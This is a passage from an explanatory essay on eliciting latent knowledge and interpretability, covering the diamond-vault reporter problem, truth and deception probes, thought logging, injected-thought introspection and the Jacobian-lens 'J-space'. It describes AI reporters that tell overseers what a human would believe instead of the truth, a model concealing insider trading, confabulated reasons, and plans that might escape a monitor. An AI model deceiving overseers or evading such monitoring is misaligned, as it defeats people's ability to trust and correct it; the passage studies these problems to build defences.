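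People would often mislabel the cases that matter most, but they can label easier ones, such as those where a weak AI system operates the actuators and any tampering is obvious. Perhaps a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". Christiano and colleagues then compare two reporters. The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and picks the matching value of the person's variable. The human simulator takes only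 the actions and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A robber takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and clumsily covers the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A complicated plan swaps it for a perfect fake | No reliable label | Gone | Still there |

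The direct translator and the human simulator agree in every case that people can label correctly, so they have the same training error on those cases, and more labels of this kind will not separate them. When some labels are mistaken, training favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. If misleading footage makes people mislabel 10 cases in 1,000, the direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels, while the human simulator makes the same mistakes and disagrees with none.

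Training could still find the direct translator if it is simpler than a reporter that imitates the person. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, which favors the translator. But if the predictor's model is enormous and the person's is small, imitating the person could take less computation than translating. Even if "the diamond is on the pedestal" is a natural latent, so that the predictor's model must contain it in some form, these labels don't ensure that training produces the reporter that reads it.

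Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state, since a simulator that uses only the footage would ignore most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw the footage would be 70% confident that the diamond was there. The reporter could answer "yes" 70% of the time, using arbitrary digits of the predictor's state to choose when. Its answers would depend on the state without reporting anything the state represents. A test that changes a state by hand must therefore check that the output changes in the way the state's content requires, not just that it changes.

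These counterexamples show that the training could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case. They accept that a real predictor would be much messier than their networks, but doubt that the messiness would make honesty easier to train. That seems a fair standard for a guarantee, but someone who would settle for a reporter that usually works needs experiments to learn how often training produces each kind of reporter.

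### Finding a glider inside a predictor

Building a direct translator on purpose requires a way to find the diamond among the predictor's variables. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* develops a method for a much simpler world. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal after four steps.

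Some scientists can observe only two cells, through sensors A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A glider takes 4 × 25 = 100 steps to get from one to the other. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001%

of steps. The actual figure is 0.01%, a hundred times higher. The scientists suppose that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a "glider" without knowing what it consists of. They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. As it happens, the model works by filling a grid at random and running the rules of the game.

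The proposal is to look for the glider in the explanation of why the model produces so many of these A–B patterns. We can't explain them if we treat every cell as independent. But suppose we add that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, that the squares ahead of it are usually empty, and that the glider then crosses A and B. This predicts a rate of about 0.004%, 40 times the rate expected from coincidence but still below the actual rate. To check whether a new A–B pattern comes from a glider, we look at whether the steps of this explanation took place, including whether the five cells appeared and whether their path was clear.

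The correlation between the sensors may have other causes too, such as another pattern, called an acorn, that occasionally grows until it sets off both. The scientists could therefore consider every explanation that accounts for, say, 99.9% of the correlation in the training data, and reject a new case if any of these explanations fails to cover it. An explanation that leaves out acorns still accounts for nearly all the correlation, so the test rejects cases in which an acorn set off the sensors.

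The test may also reject real gliders. The explanation above was about gliders that form by chance at the start, but a glider can also come from a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps emitting them. The scientists wanted a detector of gliders and have built a detector of unusual events. The suggested repair is to look for the latest common cause of the two firings. An explanation then has to cover both the correlation in the training data and why A and B each fired this time. It must include the step from a glider at A with a clear path to a signal at B, which explains the correlation, and the glider that caused the new firings, wherever it came from. Together these cover the new pattern, so a glider from a gun should count. If one glider had set off A and a different one had set off B, we could explain each firing separately, and the test would reject the pair.

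This is the same idea as Yudkowsky's "Sun", which is further out than the retina because it explains warmth as well as brightness. The Alignment Research Center also tries to show how to find the common cause inside a model that nobody has labelled, but it is not sure that its approach works. It isn't clear what it means to explain a correlation in a single case. The test could also reject everything. Any new case has some rare feature, and we can split the explanation into one part for cases with that feature and another for cases without it. Dropping the first part hardly affects how well we explain the training data, but it leaves the new case unexplained. The Center hopes to define explanations in a way that rules out such splits.

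The same method would identify a strawberry as the usual common cause of a certain shape, colour, flavour and pattern of seeds. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should count, but neither a convincing laboratory fake nor an atom-for-atom copy should. The copy is excluded because a copying machine, not the usual history of strawberries, brought its properties together. This resembles the historical theories' verdict on Swampman. The post says this result seemed mistaken at first but right on reflection. It does seem right for the vault, whose owner may want that very diamond back, but someone who wants to eat a strawberry would probably be happy with the copy. A method for finding referents in a predictor must therefore still take into account whether the listener's meaning includes copies.

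### Probes for truth

A truth probe is a very simple reporter. It takes a language model's activations as the model processes a statement and outputs a probability that the statement is true. To train one in the ordinary way, researchers need to know which statements are true, so they face the labelling problem again.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels by using logic. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements. Training adjusts the probe to make the following penalty small:

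(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes a probe for giving 0.5 to everything. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a penalty of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

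But many properties besides truth belong to exactly one statement in each pair. A probe that labelled every truth false and every falsehood true would have a penalty of zero. So would a probe for what most people believe, provided they have an opinion on each question. On the robot's bad afternoons, a probe for what someone watching the camera feed would think gives 1 to "The door is open" and 0 to "The door is not open". These outputs are consistent with each other, but they are wrong. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann made this kind of objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They also tested the method, along with one that uses labels, and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, the probes trained with labels often did badly when statements contained "not".

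In a second paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal state should meet to count as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: it is usually right about matters on which the model has good information.
- Coherence: it treats logically related statements consistently.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

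The consistency method tests part of the second standard. Testing the fourth requires an intervention like those on Othello-GPT. Even together, the four standards may not distinguish a state about the world from a state about what people think, because both help a model predict human writing. The two differ in accuracy when people are wrong, so a tester who knows better than most people can tell them apart by asking about common misconceptions, but nobody has that knowledge in the vault case.

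More recent probes are designed to detect deception instead of truth. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3, partly by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, which included cases where the model concealed insider trading. Goldowsky-Dill's team still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. Such a probe can help show whether the output reports the model's state, but not whether that state is right about the world, so it should not flag an honest mistake.

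### Recovering beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to recover an AI system's propositional attitudes, or something like them, to understand it. Propositional attitudes are states like believing that it is hot outside, or wanting it to be. If researchers find only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, they can't tell whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them. If they find the complete proposition that a war will break out, they still need to know whether the system expects a war or has one as its goal.

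He calls the long-term target "thought logging". A thought logger would use the facts about a system's computations, and perhaps some about its surroundings, to list the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every proposition q. But one could log only the attitudes that are active or important.

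Chalmers finds that each existing method supplies only part of this. Probes can recover whole propositions in small artificial worlds. One group trained a model on texts such as "The key is in the chest" and could use probes to determine which container held what. Another group used separate probes for names and countries, and a third to match them, to recover propositions like "Greg lives in Italy". But the researchers needed to know the facts to train the probes, and the probes could find only the kinds of proposition they were built for.

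Editing experiments start from a model's output. Researchers located the activity most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted the model there until the output was "Rome". The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet its completion of "Rome has a tower called" did not mention the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had not created a belief that the model could use in every direction.

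A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's activations using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers trained one with 34 million units on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 100 units were active at any moment. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, though Claude itself did much of the interpreting. This method can find things nobody thought to look for, but it mostly finds concepts and doesn't show how they combine.

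Many models now write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer. But this written reasoning leaves things out and sometimes gives false reasons for the answer.

There is also a problem of principle, because a logger needs a theory of what gives states their content to get from computations to attitudes, and nobody has a complete one. Chalmers hopes that an incomplete theory will be enough for some systems and some attitudes, and that work on AI will help improve it. If content depends on a system's surroundings, a logger that examined only the computations would produce identical logs for the twin robots, even though their registers are about different doors. Chalmers suggests either giving the logger facts about the environment or settling for contents such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For the robots, "the door in front of this camera" would be enough for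 most purposes, since the technician who reads the log usually knows where the camera is.

Others may object that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs to log. Chalmers replies that a log could use weaker notions that don't require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Researchers could then build the log without settling what a mind is, but a weaker notion of belief supports weaker predictions about what else the system will do.

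### Reports that a model makes about itself

A model's reports about its own states are in one way easier to test than its reports about the world. Researchers can change the model's activations themselves, so they can check its reports about them without relying on anyone's judgment for the correct answer.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models could notice and identify a thought that he had injected. To find the activity pattern for a word, he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about" that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about.

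Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so a model doesn't qualify if it infers that it has bread on its mind from noticing that it is writing about bread. The model must also have registered that it is in the state, rather than just having an urge to produce a word. The experiments give only indirect evidence of this last condition. A model asked whether it has noticed an injected thought would not answer "yes" just because it had an urge to write "bread".

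Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one. Some versions with different final training, designed to refuse fewer requests, raised many false alarms, as did models without any final training. Injecting the same patterns did not make the models answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the patterns weren't simply making them agreeable. Random patterns produced detections only at a much higher strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

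The zero is less reassuring than it looks. If the true rate of false alarms were 3%, a run of 100 trials would still have none about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Suppose that one conversation in 100 contained an injection and the model reported 20% of them. With a false alarm rate of 3%, the share of its reports that were correct would be

0.01 × 0.2 / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 6%.

With a rate of 0.1%, it would be about 67%. So the experiment is good evidence that some reports depend on the state they describe, but it doesn't show how much to trust a single report.

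*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also reports no false alarms across a range of prompts. The model detected injected concepts best when answering as the assistant character from its final training, which suggests that this training brings out most of the ability. Developers can also train this ability directly. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to name injected concepts, including ones not used in that training, such as "volcano".

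But noticing a thought and knowing what it is about may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could often detect an injection without being able to identify the concept, and their wrong guesses were common, concrete words like "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to guess the right concept. In such cases, the state behind the report seems to be about a disturbance rather than a particular concept. A report of "an injected thought about apples" would then be right about the injection but wrong about the apples, and a listener could not tell this from the words.

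In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally it replied that the word was an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the forced answer, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for choosing it. This report was wrong apparently because the model relied on a record of what it had been about to write, which Lindsey had altered. D misrepresents in the same way on shadowy afternoons, except that here the state is about the model's own past.

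### Which of a model's states reach its words

A model could report some of its states accurately while others, which it can't report, control what it does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published evidence of such a division in July 2026. They looked for the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to produce a given word, now or later, in contexts of many kinds. If *h*ₗ is the activation at layer *l*, and *h*(final) is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one, they calculated

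*J*ₗ = the average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*ₗ

over a thousand texts. This measures how a small change at layer *l* typically affects the end of the calculation, from which one can read off the words it favours. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives. The "J-space" consists of the activity that a small number of these word directions can account for.

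In their first test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". To test whether this part of the activity was special, they divided the full pattern for a concept, found as in Lindsey's experiments, into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance.

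| What they swapped | How often the new item reached the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% |
| The part of the concept's pattern inside the J-space | 59% |
| The rest of the pattern | 5% |

The effect of the remainder fell to zero when the concept was also blocked from re-entering the J-space at later layers. So most of a model's activity about a concept seems to have little direct influence on what it reports about that concept.

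They also adapted the injected-thought experiment by starting the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. When nothing had been injected, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. When they injected the direction for another word, such as "lightning", during the question, the model named that word in most trials. This rate is higher than Lindsey's 20%, but the two are not comparable, because a reply that begins by claiming a detection can't go on to report that there was none. The test therefore measures how well a model names a thought, not how often it falsely reports one.

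The model also uses the J-space for reasoning that it doesn't write down. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the intermediate step "spider". Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps changed the answer as intended 54% of the time in the smallest of three models and 70% in the other two.

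Another result is more worrying for anyone who relies on a model's reports. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the Spanish direction in its internal state with the French one. The model then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Something in the model continued to track the real language and guide its writing, while its answers to questions came from a state that was wrong. Both answers depended on an internal state, as a sincere report should, but they would have misled a listener about how the model would continue the passage.

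The converse also happens. The researchers found pairs of options where the model clearly preferred one, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and started the model's reply with the option it did not prefer. The lens then strongly showed the word "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it did not prefer. The lens shows only that the model was disposed towards a word. An unspoken objection could explain that disposition, but other explanations are possible.

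Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that reading the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous plan. The plan might have no single-token name, or repeated training might have made the behaviour automatic, in which case the behaviour need not pass through the J-space. The lens also lists words without showing how they fit together, which is the gap Chalmers identified between concepts and propositions. If a lens on the vault's predictor showed "diamond", "camera" and "fake", the owner would have good reason to investigate, but would not know whether the predictor represented the diamond as fake or only the picture of it.
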